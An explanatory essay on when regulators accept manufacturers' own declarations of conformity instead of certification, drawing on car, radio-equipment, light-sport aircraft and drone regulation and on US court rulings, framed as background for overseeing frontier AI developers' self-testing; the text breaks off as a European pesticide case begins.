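# When regulators rely on manufacturers' own performance claims instead of certification, and what this means for frontier AI

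## What does it mean for a regulator to rely on a manufacturer's word?

Many products go on sale before any public body has tested them. The regulator accepts the manufacturer's statement that a product meets the rules, or is safe within certain limits, and usually keeps the right to check later. Cars in the United States, much electronic equipment and a large share of the goods in European shops are sold this way. The main alternative is certification, in which a body independent of the maker and the buyer reviews the evidence and issues the statement. Regulators now face the same choice with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results.

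In a hypothetical case, a company sells a small inspection drone and states in the manual that it is safe in winds of up to 12 metres a second. An operator applies for a permit to fly it over a town, and the regulator copies that figure into the permit as an operating limit, which is a bound on how people may use the product. An operator who flies the drone in winds of 14 metres a second breaks the terms of the permit.

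At this point the regulator knows that the company made the claim and can be held to it, but it knows little about the drone. "Safe" could mean that the drone stays in the air, that it holds its position to within a metre, or that it can still get home on half a battery. Twelve metres a second could be a ten-minute average or a peak. The difference matters because the force of wind on a body grows roughly with the square of the wind's speed, so a gust of 18 metres a second pushes about 2.25 times as hard as a steady wind of 12. An engineer may have flown the drone in such weather, or someone may have worked the figure out from the motor's data sheet. The figure may be right, or even cautious, but the regulator cannot tell, and writing it into the permit gave it legal force without adding any evidence.

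### Declaration and certification

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), an international technical standard. It classifies those who assess a product by their relation to it. The first party provides the product, for example as its designer, maker or seller. The second party has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Any of them can review the evidence, decide that it shows the product meets specified requirements, and issue a statement saying so. Issuing that statement is called attestation. First-party attestation is called a declaration and third-party attestation of a product is called certification, while second-party attestation has no name of its own.

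ISO/IEC list those who enforce consumer-protection law among the second parties, as representatives of users, so a regulator's own approval is strictly neither a declaration nor a certification. A consultant who works on a manufacturer's behalf and under its control still does first-party work, because the category depends on control. The standard treats freedom from bias and conflicts of interest as a separate property, which it calls impartiality. A laboratory could be outside the manufacturer's control and still have a financial interest in pleasing it to win more work.

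A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17050-1 (*Conformity assessment*, 2004), requires a declaration to rest on the results of a suitable assessment, such as testing, measurement or inspection, which the maker may do itself. The declaration must identify the issuer and the product, list the standards or other requirements that the product meets, state any limits on the declaration's validity, and be signed by an authorised person. A declaration for a production run covers every item delivered. The maker must also have a procedure for reviewing the declaration if the design changes significantly, the standards change, or information suggests that the product may no longer conform. The standard recommends, but does not require, that someone other than the signatory review the assessment results.

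By this measure, the drone maker's sentence is not yet a declaration, because it names no requirement. To make it one, the company would have to sign a statement that a specific model, running specific software, passes a specific test. The test might require the drone to hold its position to within two metres for ten minutes, at full load, in a steady wind of 12 metres a second with gusts to 18. Such a claim is much easier to check later because it is clear what would make it false.

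### Four kinds of support

A manufacturer's signed statement may be backed by a great deal of evidence or by none. Regulators can sort the support for a claim into four levels by asking who produced the evidence and who has looked at it.

In the weakest case, the regulator has only the manufacturer's statement, here the figure of 12 metres a second in the manual. The company may have tested the drone thoroughly, but that doesn't help the regulator if nobody outside the company has a right to see the tests.

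On the second rung, the maker backs its statement with a technical file of tests, calculations and records, which the regulator may demand to see. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17050-2, 2004), the second part of the declaration standard, requires makers to keep these papers so that a reader can trace the declaration back to them. Its stated aims are to raise confidence in the declaration and to help authorities with later checks. The drone company's file might hold the logs of ten flights on a windy airfield, the calibration record of the wind gauge and a calculation of motor thrust. The regulator has not read the file and knows only that the company must be able to produce one, and that a thin one could cause the company trouble.

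The third rung is reviewed evidence, which the regulator or another outsider has read and judged. A reviewer of the drone file may notice that the company made all ten flights with no load, and that ten flights can establish little. A drone that crashed on one flight in four in such wind would still complete ten flights without a crash about one time in eighteen. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming a claim about something that has already happened, such as the ten flights, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An operating limit is a claim about future use, so even if the reviewer verifies every line of the flight log, she may find the limit no more than plausible. She also sees only the flights that the company chose to record.

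The strongest evidence is an independent result, which an outside party gets by running its own test or repeating the manufacturer's. For example, a laboratory might buy three drones from a shop and fly them in a wind tunnel. The result depends little on the manufacturer's honesty or on what it chose to keep in the file. But the three drones may differ from the next thousand, and the smooth airflow in a wind tunnel is very different from the wind on a street between tall buildings.

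The ladder does not match the two legal forms exactly. A certifier may only review the maker's papers, while a declaration may cite tests by an outside laboratory, though under 17050-1 the maker remains just as responsible. A higher rung gives the regulator better grounds for believing a claim, but it does not make the claim more accurate, since a careful company's bare statement can be closer to the truth than a careless laboratory's report.

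### Where regulators already accept declarations

In the United States, federal law requires car manufacturers to certify that each vehicle meets every safety standard that applies to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) counted more than 60 such standards. The agency does not approve vehicles before sale, and manufacturers do not have to run its tests. They may rely on computer simulation or engineering analysis, provided that they take "reasonable care". NHTSA calls this self-certification, but ISO/IEC ask people not to use that word because it invites confusion with the work of certification bodies. In ISO/IEC's terms, the manufacturer's label on the car is a declaration.

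NHTSA then checks a sample. Each year its compliance office buys vehicles from ordinary dealers and has independent laboratories test them, under a programme that dates from 1968, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* (last revised in 2013). Most American cars are therefore on the second rung, and a few models a year reach the fourth.

This arrangement is harder to apply to cars without steering wheels. One federal test of stability control uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a set pattern, so NHTSA cannot run it on these cars. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA took the view that a maker could not validly certify a vehicle against a standard unless the agency had some way to verify the result. It withdrew that view in a 2020 notice, saying that it misread the law and held back new designs. NHTSA now said that a careful maker could certify such a car, and that where the agency could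 not run its own test, it might examine the maker's basis for certifying instead. It thus accepted that it would sometimes have to rely on the third rung of the ladder.

In July 2022 Zoox, a developer of self-driving taxis, announced that it had certified a vehicle with no traditional driving controls as meeting all the applicable standards. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency ordered the company to explain the basis for its certification that September, opened an inquiry in March 2023, inspected two vehicles, and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent breaches. The inquiry ended in August 2025 without a formal finding. Zoox had applied for an exemption, and NHTSA granted it on the condition, among others, that the company cover up or remove every statement that the vehicle complied. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* later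 allowed commercial use as well, exempting a Zoox car from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes and crash protection, under closer oversight. Almost two and a half years passed between Zoox's announcement and the inspection report, for a fleet of 64 vehicles, which shows how long a manufacturer's declaration can stand while a regulator examines it. NHTSA described Zoox as an outlier in the industry, so the case doesn't show how often manufacturers' certifications are wrong.

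The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio and telephone equipment, applies stricter approval procedures to devices that are more likely to cause harmful interference, according to *FCC Reforms Its Equipment Approval Processes* (2017), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, which transmit on purpose, need certification. Equipment that does not intentionally transmit to other devices can use a supplier's declaration instead, according to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a note from the law firm Lerman Senter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, the responsible company makes the measurements and does not have to send the commission a sample or data unless the commission asks.

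The FCC has both loosened and tightened its conditions for accepting a company's word. *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (FCC, 2017) merged two older self-approval procedures into one. The stricter of the two had required an accredited laboratory. *General Equipment Authorization Topics* (Rodriguez, 2018), a set of FCC slides, listed accreditation as no longer necessary, though the responsible party had to be in the United States and an official acting for it had to sign the test report. More recently, FCC (2025) barred laboratories that a "prohibited entity" owns or controls from both the declaration and certification routes. In 2026 the FCC asked for comment on making companies register the equipment they sell on a declaration, which would at least show it what is being sold that way.

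The CE mark in Europe works similarly for many goods, including household electrical equipment. The manufacturer assesses the product, keeps the technical file and signs the declaration, though some riskier products need assessment by an outside body. Aviation authorities also accept declarations for some aircraft and operations.

All these statements reflect only the responsible party's own determination. The 2017 text of the US Code of Federal Regulations makes this explicit for telephone equipment by forbidding anyone to give the impression that a supplier's declaration reflects anything more.

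### Why regulators accept them

The manufacturer knows the most about its product. The drone company has the drawings, the prototypes that crashed and the complaints of early customers, and a regulator that wanted to know as much would have to repeat much of the development work. NIST's *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a short paper from the US government's standards institute, stresses that declarations let a manufacturer choose a convenient laboratory it trusts, avoid the cost and uncertainty of mandatory testing in a designated laboratory abroad, and get to market sooner. The paper counts declarations as a saving for regulators too, but adds that they may be unsuitable where technical infrastructure is lacking or where they would compromise health, safety or the environment.

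Shortage of staff is another common reason for accepting declarations, but it is a weaker one than it looks, because the checking still has to be done after sale. No agency could test every model against every standard before sale, so declarations prevent a queue. But an authority must then carry out market surveillance, which means checking products already sold or in use. *Conformity Assessment Supports Compliance at Market Entry*, guidance from CLASP, a non-profit that works on efficient appliances, recommends declarations where the risk of non-compliance is low and market surveillance is well resourced. Where money for surveillance is short, it recommends third-party testing and certification. It says that third-party checks typically bring much higher compliance, but gives no figures. On this advice, a regulator with few inspectors has a reason to avoid declarations, unless somebody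 else does the checking.

Relying on a maker's claim is very different from having no oversight. American car makers must build vehicles that meet the standards and take reasonable care in certifying that they do. If a car fails to meet them, the manufacturer has to tell the owners and repair the fault for free, however careful it was. If it was careless, it may also face civil penalties. The drone regulator could be in a similar position. If the law allows, it can ask for the flight logs at any time, buy a drone and test it, lower the limit to 8 metres a second, or withdraw the permit. Without oversight, there would be no limit to lower and no duty to answer the regulator. But the regulator learns nothing about the drone from these powers until it uses them, and one that has never asked for a file knows about as much as one that had only the manual.

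## How do aviation regulators accept declarations, and what did checking them show?

A large passenger aircraft needs government certification of its design before it enters service, though the regulator still leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Since 2004, the United States has used a much less demanding system for small recreational aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, lets the manufacturer state in writing that an aircraft meets an industry standard, and issues an airworthiness certificate partly based on that statement. A few years after the system began, the FAA visited a sample of the businesses involved and found that most could not fully back up the statements.

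### What the manufacturer signs

The light-sport category of 2004 covered small aeroplanes with at most two seats, gliders, powered parachutes, balloons, airships and "trikes", which hang a motorised seat under a fabric wing. About 3,650 of these aircraft were on the American register in October 2024, according to the FAA's *Continued Operational Safety (COS) Report* (2025). Manufacturers and the FAA both take part in writing the requirements, through a committee of ASTM International, a body that publishes technical standards. The FAA then accepts the resulting documents, which it calls consensus standards. It does not approve the design or the factory, according to the FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to a later reform of the system.

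The manufacturer signs a statement of compliance for each aircraft it delivers. The FAA's *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012), a policy notice, sets out what the statement must contain. The manufacturer identifies the aircraft by serial number, names the standard it used, and claims that the aircraft meets that standard and matches the company's own design data. It also claims to have tested the aircraft on the ground and in the air and found it fit for safe operation. Finally, it promises to give the operating, maintenance and training documents to anyone interested, to watch for safety problems and issue directives to correct them, and to give the FAA unrestricted access to its facilities on request.

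Because of these promises, the statement covers the company as well as the aircraft. The FAA takes them to mean that the manufacturer must keep enough engineering data and enough engineers to deal with faults for as long as its aircraft stay on the American register. A small firm that built a good aeroplane still could not properly sign the form if it had no way to trace its customers and warn them about a fault such as a cracked bracket.

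It is less clear what evidence manufacturers must have for their claims about the aircraft. ASTM (2016) published a guide to compiling objective evidence of compliance, but the guide is only advisory. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Production Acceptance*, the manufacturer test-flies each new aircraft to check that it achieves the performance stated in the manufacturer's own pilot's handbook. This flight can catch a badly fitted wing, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong figure in the handbook, because a company that misjudged the safe top speed during development would test every later aircraft against the same wrong figure.

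Before issuing a certificate, an FAA inspector or an FAA-designated private person examines the finished aircraft and its paperwork. The inspector judges whether the aircraft is in a condition for safe operation, but relies on the manufacturer's statement that it meets the standard. The inspection might reveal a loose control cable, but it can't show whether the wing would hold at the load the standard requires. The engineering basis for the government certificate is therefore mainly the manufacturer's declaration. This is the second rung of the four-rung ladder, because the FAA has a right to see the evidence but normally has not looked at it.

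### The visits of 2008 and 2009

When the FAA proposed the system in 2002, it said its inspectors would rely on manufacturers' statements unless its experience with a particular manufacturer gave them reason not to. But because the FAA approved neither designs nor factories, it had few ways other than accidents to gain such experience. In 2008, as the number of aircraft grew quickly, the FAA decided to assess the industry.

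The FAA planned to send two-person teams on day-long visits to 29 randomly selected businesses, with advice from a manufacturers' association, according to Plane & Pilot's *FAA Begins "Assessment" of LSA Industry*. Between September 2008 and March 2009, the teams visited 30 U.S. facilities belonging to 14 manufacturers and 16 distributors. All of them cooperated and gave the teams full access.

The FAA's initial comments on the light-sport manufacturers it visited were favourable. Partway through the visits, it told the industry that the main problems concerned paperwork and that it had found no safety problems, according to *FAA gives light sport industry a progress report*, from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. After 23 visits, an FAA manager wrote in a letter that the agency was "confident" that these companies' compliance could match that of commercial aircraft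 manufacturers. Plane & Pilot's *After Assessments, FAA Expresses Confidence in LSA* quoted the letter with approval. After the last visit, another official reported "good" levels of compliance, according to AVweb's *FAA Says Second Phase Of S-LSA Manufacturer Audits Is Complete*, though the agency had not yet analysed its data. That summer, FlightGlobal expected the industry to get a passing grade.

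The FAA's *Light-Sport Aircraft Manufacturer Assessment* (2010), the final report, was much less favourable. Most of the facilities "could not fully demonstrate their ability to comply with certain consensus standards". The team concluded that manufacturers were signing statements for aircraft that might not fully meet those standards, and that the FAA should reconsider relying on the statements alone. The FAA put this more strongly in the 2012 notice, writing that most facilities could not fully substantiate that the aircraft they had signed for met the standards, so the FAA could not determine that they did.

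Some manufacturers lacked ordinary quality control, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Distributors, who often assembled aircraft that arrived in crates, seldom used the manufacturer's procedures or records. The FAA warned that the resulting aircraft might be too poorly documented to verify easily. It also found that both the industry and the FAA's own designees knew too little about the rules and standards. This is perhaps the most awkward finding for the regulator, because designees were among the people who reviewed these statements before each certificate was issued, and a review adds little if the reviewer doesn't know the requirements.

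In its executive summary, the FAA wrote only that "the majority" of the 30 facilities it sampled fell short. It claimed a 93 per cent confidence level that the sample represented the whole industry, but a confidence level means little without a margin of error. For a simple random sample of 30 in which about half fail, the margin at that level is plus or minus about 16.5 percentage points (1.81 × √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.165), and somewhat less if the sample covered a large share of a small industry. If 16 of the 30 fell short, the share across the industry could plausibly have been anywhere from 37 to 70 per cent, whereas if 25 did, it was almost certainly a majority.

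Distributors also made up more than half of the sampled facilities, and the teams did not visit factories abroad. By the FAA's count, 34 of the 62 active manufacturers in 2017 were outside the United States. Some distributors may have failed to produce test records that a manufacturer abroad did have. That would still be a failure of the system, since the FAA could not see the records either, but it is a different failure from never having done the tests.

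### Unproven and unsafe

A manufacturer that cannot substantiate its statement may have built a sound aircraft but kept poor records, or it may have skipped a test that the aircraft would have passed or one that it would have failed. The visits could not tell these cases apart because the teams examined systems and documents and did not repeat the engineering tests. AOPA's *LSA audit standards could address issues in FAA report* described the problem as a lack of procedures for demonstrating compliance, which is a fair account of the finding but does not establish whether the aircraft complied.

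Between July 2004 and September 2024, light-sport aircraft had 96 fatal accidents, which killed 126 people. From 2013 to 2023, the years for which the FAA has estimates of flying time, there were 62 fatal accidents in about 2.33 million hours, or roughly 2.7 per 100,000 hours. The FAA attributed 84 of the 96 accidents to the pilot and counted design or manufacture as a cause or contributing factor in the other 12 (one in eight). This is some evidence that most manufacturers were not signing declarations for dangerous aircraft, since design or manufacture would then probably have contributed to a larger share of the accidents.

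But the record is a weak test of whether the statements were true. An aircraft can breach a standard for years without crashing, especially if the standard matters only in rare conditions, as seat belt strength does in a crash. The figures also leave out aircraft that moved from the light-sport category to an experimental one, in which six people have died. The FAA's summary of its visits doesn't name the companies, so nobody can use it to check whether those with the least documentation had the worst accidents.

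Some of the twelve accidents relate directly to operating limits. The FAA lists 11 accidents and incidents, four of them fatal, in which incorrect or insufficient data in the pilot's handbook played a part. In three more, one of them fatal, the airspeed indicator had the wrong markings. A pilot who stays below the red line on that dial is relying on the manufacturer's declaration. The FAA says that manufacturers have since corrected all the faults it identified, and the latest case it knows of a manufacturing fault dates from June 2015.

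The Zodiac, a light two-seater, shows how serious a design problem can be. The FAA published its *Zodiac Special Review Team Report* (2010) after several of the aircraft suffered structural failures in flight. The Zodiac was sold both as a kit for amateurs and as a factory-built light-sport aircraft, for which the manufacturer signed the usual statement. The FAA had been monitoring the design since 2006, more than three years before the special review. The case shows that a design can have a structural problem for some time after the manufacturer signs a statement and before a regulator resolves it, but one design cannot show that the statements were generally unreliable.

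Most light-sport aircraft were probably reasonably safe, but it seems that in 2009 neither the FAA nor many of the companies could have proved it. The FAA treats this lack of proof as a problem in itself. Under audit rules it wrote later, it can stop a manufacturer from signing any more statements if an aircraft is in "an undetermined state of conformance", without showing that anything is wrong with the aircraft.

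### The 2012 notice and the audits

In June 2012, more than two years after the report, the FAA published a response saying that its original policy of relying on manufacturers' statements should be reconsidered and that the agency needed to be more involved. It kept the statements but became stricter about who may sign them. A person who cannot show the ability to do everything in the statement does not count as the manufacturer, and the FAA will not issue certificates for that person's aircraft. Anyone who makes a fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statement on the form may also violate a federal rule against falsification (14 CFR 21.2).

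This largely targeted imports. American companies had been receiving aircraft in pieces from abroad, assembling them, and declaring themselves the manufacturer. Other aircraft came from countries that had no aviation agreement with the United States and passed through one that did, where somebody signed the form. Sometimes a foreign firm took responsibility for part of the statement and an American firm for the rest. A declaration makes a named party responsible, but many of these signers could not do what the statement promised, such as tracking faults and issuing corrections. They often had neither the design data nor the factory.

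The notice let aircraft already flying keep their certificates if they met all the other requirements. But the FAA warned that some companies might be unable or unwilling to take on their duties, and that their existing aircraft could then lose their place in the light-sport category. If a manufacturer disappeared, the FAA would not take over its duties. Owners might have to move their aircraft into the experimental category, so people who had bought the aircraft in good faith would bear part of the consequences of an unsupported declaration.

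The FAA's *Special Light-Sport Aircraft Audit Program* (2013) turned the one-off assessment into regular oversight. The FAA picks manufacturers for audit using safety data and industry information, including news of new companies and models. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once after an accident or a warning. Auditors should not examine a company whose aircraft they have certified. If they find a problem that affects an aircraft's eligibility for its certificate, the manufacturer may not sign further statements until the problem is resolved. The FAA can also withhold new certificates, act against the certificates of aircraft already in service, or investigate possible falsification.

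These are strong powers, and an audit moves a manufacturer up to the third rung, where an outsider has read the evidence. But the FAA shares its annual summary of audit results only within its certification service, so buyers can't learn from it whether the share of manufacturers with unsupported statements has fallen since 2009. In April 2025 the FAA updated the order, mainly to move the audits from its policy division to its oversight division.

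While it was setting up the audits, the FAA was already planning to rely on manufacturers again. Its *AIR Strategic Plan For Light-Sport Aircraft*, first published in August 2012, less than two months after the notice, included an "exit strategy" that would replace FAA audits with internal and industry-led ones. A revision in August 2015 replaced that phrase with "scalable oversight". The FAA now said it intended to keep overseeing the industry, but would rely more on companies' own audits and statements as their success rates rose, and could tighten oversight again if the rates fell. It did not expect every company to succeed before it relaxed oversight. This is a sensible way to allocate inspectors' time as long as the FAA measures success rates by looking at evidence, and the plan does have it review both the statements and the companies' audit systems. If the FAA cut back those reviews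 along with the audits, it would be back where it was in 2007.

### MOSAIC

In July 2025 the FAA greatly widened the system with *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), a rule known as MOSAIC. It opens the light-sport category to helicopters and other rotorcraft, and to powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. It also removes the weight limit and allows more seats, higher speeds, retractable landing gear, new kinds of propulsion and simplified flight controls. Some of these aircraft may also do paid aerial work. The changes for pilots and maintenance took effect in October 2025, while those for certifying aircraft have an effective date of 24 July 2026, according to the FAA.

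Under the new rules, manufacturers still sign a statement for each aircraft, and the FAA still approves neither design nor production. But staff who decide whether an aircraft meets the standards must be trained to assess that, and the person who signs the statement must be trained and certified in the requirements for signing. The training requirements respond to the 2010 finding that people in the industry did not understand the rules, although the industry's own consensus standard will specify what training is enough.

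The FAA also tells buyers that manufacturers must audit themselves. It encourages audits by outside bodies but doesn't require them. A manufacturer must notify the FAA at least six months before delivering the first aircraft of a new model so that the agency can schedule an audit, but the FAA only carries one out if it has the resources. A new type of helicopter could therefore reach its first customer without anyone outside the company reviewing its evidence, if the FAA was short of staff and the company chose not to hire an auditor. The FAA advises buyers to research a model's safety record and ask the manufacturer for its training records and audit reports.

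The FAA defends the expansion mainly by arguing that the safety record since 2004 "validates certification requirements" in the earlier rule and supports widening their scope. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the record comes overwhelmingly from small, slow, simple aircraft with one or two people on board, and is weak evidence about heavier aircraft with new kinds of engine. A low number of accidents also doesn't show that manufacturers' statements were accurate, as the assessment found when it reviewed the files of an industry whose accident rate seemed ordinary.

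The agency also has a better argument. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* lists among its aims making light-sport aircraft more attractive than aircraft that face even fewer requirements. Many private pilots fly experimental aircraft, including some that amateurs built from kits. A factory-built light-sport aircraft comes with a signed statement, a written standard and a company that must report faults. If cheaper and more capable light-sport aircraft draw pilots away from home-built ones, they could make flying safer even if some of the statements are poorly supported. The benefit depends on how many buyers would otherwise have chosen an experimental aircraft and how many would have chosen one with a fully certified design. Buyers in the second group get less assurance under the new rule than they did before.

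The FAA presents this as part of a "safety continuum", in which the rigour of certification rises with the risk to the public. MOSAIC keeps light-sport aircraft in the middle of that continuum, with stricter requirements than experimental aircraft and looser ones than small aircraft with a certified design, but it greatly expands the light-sport category.

### Two schemes for drones

Regulators have other ways of accepting declarations for drones. In the United States, most drones that need registration must broadcast their identity and position by radio. To sell a drone with this function built in, a company sends the FAA a declaration that covers a model and a range of serial numbers and names the FAA-accepted method it used to meet the requirements. Under 14 CFR 89.535, the FAA evaluates the declaration and may ask for more information or documents. If it determines that the company has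 demonstrated compliance, it tells the company that it has accepted the declaration.

The FAA thus decides whether to accept the declaration itself and can later rescind its acceptance. A light-sport inspector, by contrast, mostly takes the statement as given and looks at the aircraft. The drone company must keep its supporting data for as long as it makes the drone and for two years afterwards, and it must arrange recurring independent audits. The audit rules are stricter for a drone's radio beacon than for a light-sport aeroplane, which carries people but whose manufacturer may decline an outside audit.

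The requirements are also easy to test. For example, the position a drone broadcasts must be within 100 feet of its true position with 95 per cent probability, and anyone with a good satellite receiver could buy a drone and check. But the rule lets the FAA decide how much evidence to ask for, so it may accept a declaration after reading the test data closely or after doing little more than checking that the form is complete. Outsiders who see only that the FAA accepted a declaration can't tell how closely it checked.

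The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) sets in advance how much evidence a drone operator must provide. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method, and European regulators use it to decide whether to authorise drone flights that are too risky for the standard rules. The operator assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the two risks together determine a level from I to VI. That level determines how well the operator must meet each safety objective.

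SORA rates each safety measure on its integrity, which is how much safety it provides, and its assurance, which is how good the evidence for that is. At low assurance, the applicant declares that it has achieved the required integrity. At medium assurance, it must have supporting evidence, and at high assurance, a competent third party must validate the claim. The measure's overall rating is the lower of its integrity and assurance levels, so an excellent parachute backed only by a declaration is rated low.

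One of the objectives is that the operator defines the environmental conditions in which the drone can fly safely, and keeps to them. The operator must state these conditions in the flight manual or an equivalent document, as the inspection drone's manual does with its wind limit of 12 metres a second. This requirement is the same at every level, and only the assurance changes.

For a flight at level I or II, the operator declares that it has defined the conditions. It may have copied the 12 metres a second from the manufacturer, in which case the authority is relying on the operator's declaration, which relies on the manufacturer's, and has seen no evidence for either. This is acceptable because the flight poses little danger, perhaps because the drone is small and almost nobody is underneath it.

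At level III or IV the operator needs evidence for the figure, typically from testing, analysis, simulation, inspection, a design review or past operations. It could ask the manufacturer for flight logs, or run its own tests by flying the drone at full load on several windy days and recording how far it drifts. If the manufacturer won't share its logs and the operator has no test site, it may have to accept a lower wind limit that it has evidence for, such as 8 metres a second, or give up on the flight.

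At level V or VI a competent third party has to validate the limit. It might find that the logs cover steady wind but no gusts, or that the operator measured the wind at ground level while the drone flew at 80 metres, where wind is usually stronger.

Under MOSAIC, a helicopter and a powered parachute can face different technical standards in the light-sport category, so the required integrity may rise with the risk. But the assurance hardly rises, because both reach the market on a statement that the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer can decline an outside audit, and the FAA may not have the staff to carry out its own.

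## On what conditions may a regulator accept a manufacturer's statement, and what may it conclude?

A regulator that accepts a manufacturer's figure must also say something about it in a permit, a certificate or a reply to someone who asks whether the product is safe. The evidence it has seen determines what it can honestly write. For the inspection drone's wind limit of 12 metres a second, it might write that the manufacturer has declared the limit, that the regulator has no reason to doubt it, or that the regulator finds it to be true. Officials can move from the first statement to the last without noticing, because the permit looks the same in every case.

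### Declared, not doubted, or found to be true

To conclude that "the maker has declared this", the regulator checks that the statement exists, that it covers this model of drone, and that someone with authority to bind the company signed it. This is a conclusion about a document, so the regulator doesn't need an engineer to reach it. A bare statement supports no further conclusion, but this one is enough for some purposes. The regulator can hold the operator to the limit and, if the law provides for it, act against the company when the figure turns out to be false.

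An official who has checked nothing can truthfully say "We have no reason to doubt it", so how much the statement tells a reader depends on how thoroughly the official looked. Suppose that one declaration in ten is wrong and that officials never reject a correct one. If they skim the forms and catch a tenth of the wrong declarations, about 9.1 per cent of those they accept are still wrong. If they read accident reports, customers' complaints and the technical file, and catch four-fifths of the wrong ones, the share falls to about 2.2 per cent. Officials could truthfully write the same sentence in either case, so a reader needs to know what they checked.

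To say "We find it to be true", a regulator needs evidence about this product and these conditions that it has judged for itself, and a reason why that evidence supports the claim. For an operating limit, the regulator should also put a number on the finding. The ten flights in the drone company's file are far too few for that. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a crash is below 1 per cent per flight, the regulator would need 299 flights without a crash, all similar to the flights it is about to permit. Few regulators can ask for that much evidence behind every figure in a manual, so they often have to conclude only that they have no reason to doubt the claim, though the FAA could not honestly say even that much after its light-sport visits.

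### What American courts require

American courts ask agencies to give reasons for their decisions, but don't tell them how many test reports to read. The leading case arose from a 1977 government order that manufacturers fit new cars with restraints that work without any action by the occupant, either airbags or automatic seat belts. The government expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts in about 99 per cent, mostly of a kind that owners could easily detach permanently. NHTSA withdrew the requirement, saying it could no longer predict a rise in belt use and that the equipment would cost about $1 billion. Insurers went to court to challenge the withdrawal.

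Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision, with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". NHTSA had not done so. It never considered requiring airbags alone, even though it still believed they worked. It also could not justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". An agency may act when the data do not settle a question, but it must explain the evidence it has.

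The ruling does not stop an agency from relying on a manufacturer's word. In 1978 General Motors wanted to fit a seat belt that could not be detached, and assured NHTSA that its release mechanism was as safe as an ordinary buckle. NHTSA accepted the assurance and approved the belt. The Court did not object to the approval, but it did object that NHTSA later worried about such belts trapping people without explaining why it had changed its mind. A regulator that accepts a manufacturer's assurance may therefore have to justify any later decision to abandon that position.

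By the same reasoning, an agency that wrote "we find this drone safe in winds of 12 metres a second", with only the manual in its records, would have no facts to connect to its choice. Its decision would be easier to defend if it wrote that the company had declared the limit, and that it was accepting the figure because a crash over an empty field would do little harm.

It is less clear how full the explanation must be. Four of the nine justices thought NHTSA had said enough about detachable belts. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use was 34 per cent in cars with manual belts and 84 per cent in cars with automatic ones, but NHTSA discounted the result because those cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The majority left that judgment to the agency, but still wanted NHTSA to explain why it had ignored the effect of habit, since an automatic belt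 keeps working until somebody detaches it.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Bolinder (2026) argues that they should still be highly deferential when they apply the *State Farm* test. If courts follow that advice, they will decide for themselves whether a statute lets an agency accept declarations, but will largely defer to the agency on whether it had enough evidence to accept a particular one.

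### Why immunity from suit says little about the checking

When people sue for damages after an accident, American law protects the regulator much more. On 11 July 1973, a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 that the Brazilian airline Varig was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the victims' families claimed that the fire had started in the towel bin, that the bin could not contain a fire as federal rules required it to, and that the government had been negligent in certifying the design in 1958. The courts heard the case together with one about a small air taxi that caught fire and crashed in 1968, killing four people. A trial court traced that fire to the fuel line of the cabin heater, whose installation the FAA had approved.

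Under the FAA's system, the manufacturer carried out the inspections and tests, and the agency spot-checked the work. The agency had fewer than 400 engineers and could hardly have checked everything itself. One manufacturer estimated that a new wide-body airliner would require submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports. According to their manual, inspectors were supposed to watch an inexperienced manufacturer closely and reduce their oversight as it earned their confidence.

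In the *Varig Airlines* case of 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. It said the FAA's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it". Federal law bars suits against the government over a "discretionary function", and the Court held that this exception covered both the decision to use spot checks and the inspectors' choices about what to check.

The Court did not have to decide whether the FAA had checked enough, because the statute bars such claims even if the official abused the discretion, so the ruling should not be read as approval of the checking. The records contained no sign that anyone from the FAA had looked at the towel bin or the heater. A later appeal ruling, *Collins v. United States* (OpenJurist), describes the aircraft in both cases as failing to meet FAA standards. For the towel bin, the government probably had only the manufacturer's declaration,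 even though a certificate for an entire airliner looks like a finding that the design complies.

The immunity does not cover an official who skips a mandatory step, because the official has no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because, on their account, the government had licensed it without receiving test data that its own rules required. A later appeal ruling on OpenJurist applies the same principle, that the immunity protects only decisions based on public policy considerations. But in *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), an appeals court applied the immunity to an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft. A legislature that wants regulators to be answerable in court for how they check claims therefore has to specify the required evidence in the rules rather than leave it to their judgment.

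### Pesticides and breast implants in Europe

European pesticide law requires a public authority to assess every product, but the authority works largely from the manufacturer's own tests. In September 2016 Mathieu Blaise and 20 others damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate in shops in Ariège, France. At their trial they argued that they were protecting public health. The French court asked the EU's highest court whether the pesticide regulation was valid, given that manufacturers alone carried out the tests and might present the results with bias.

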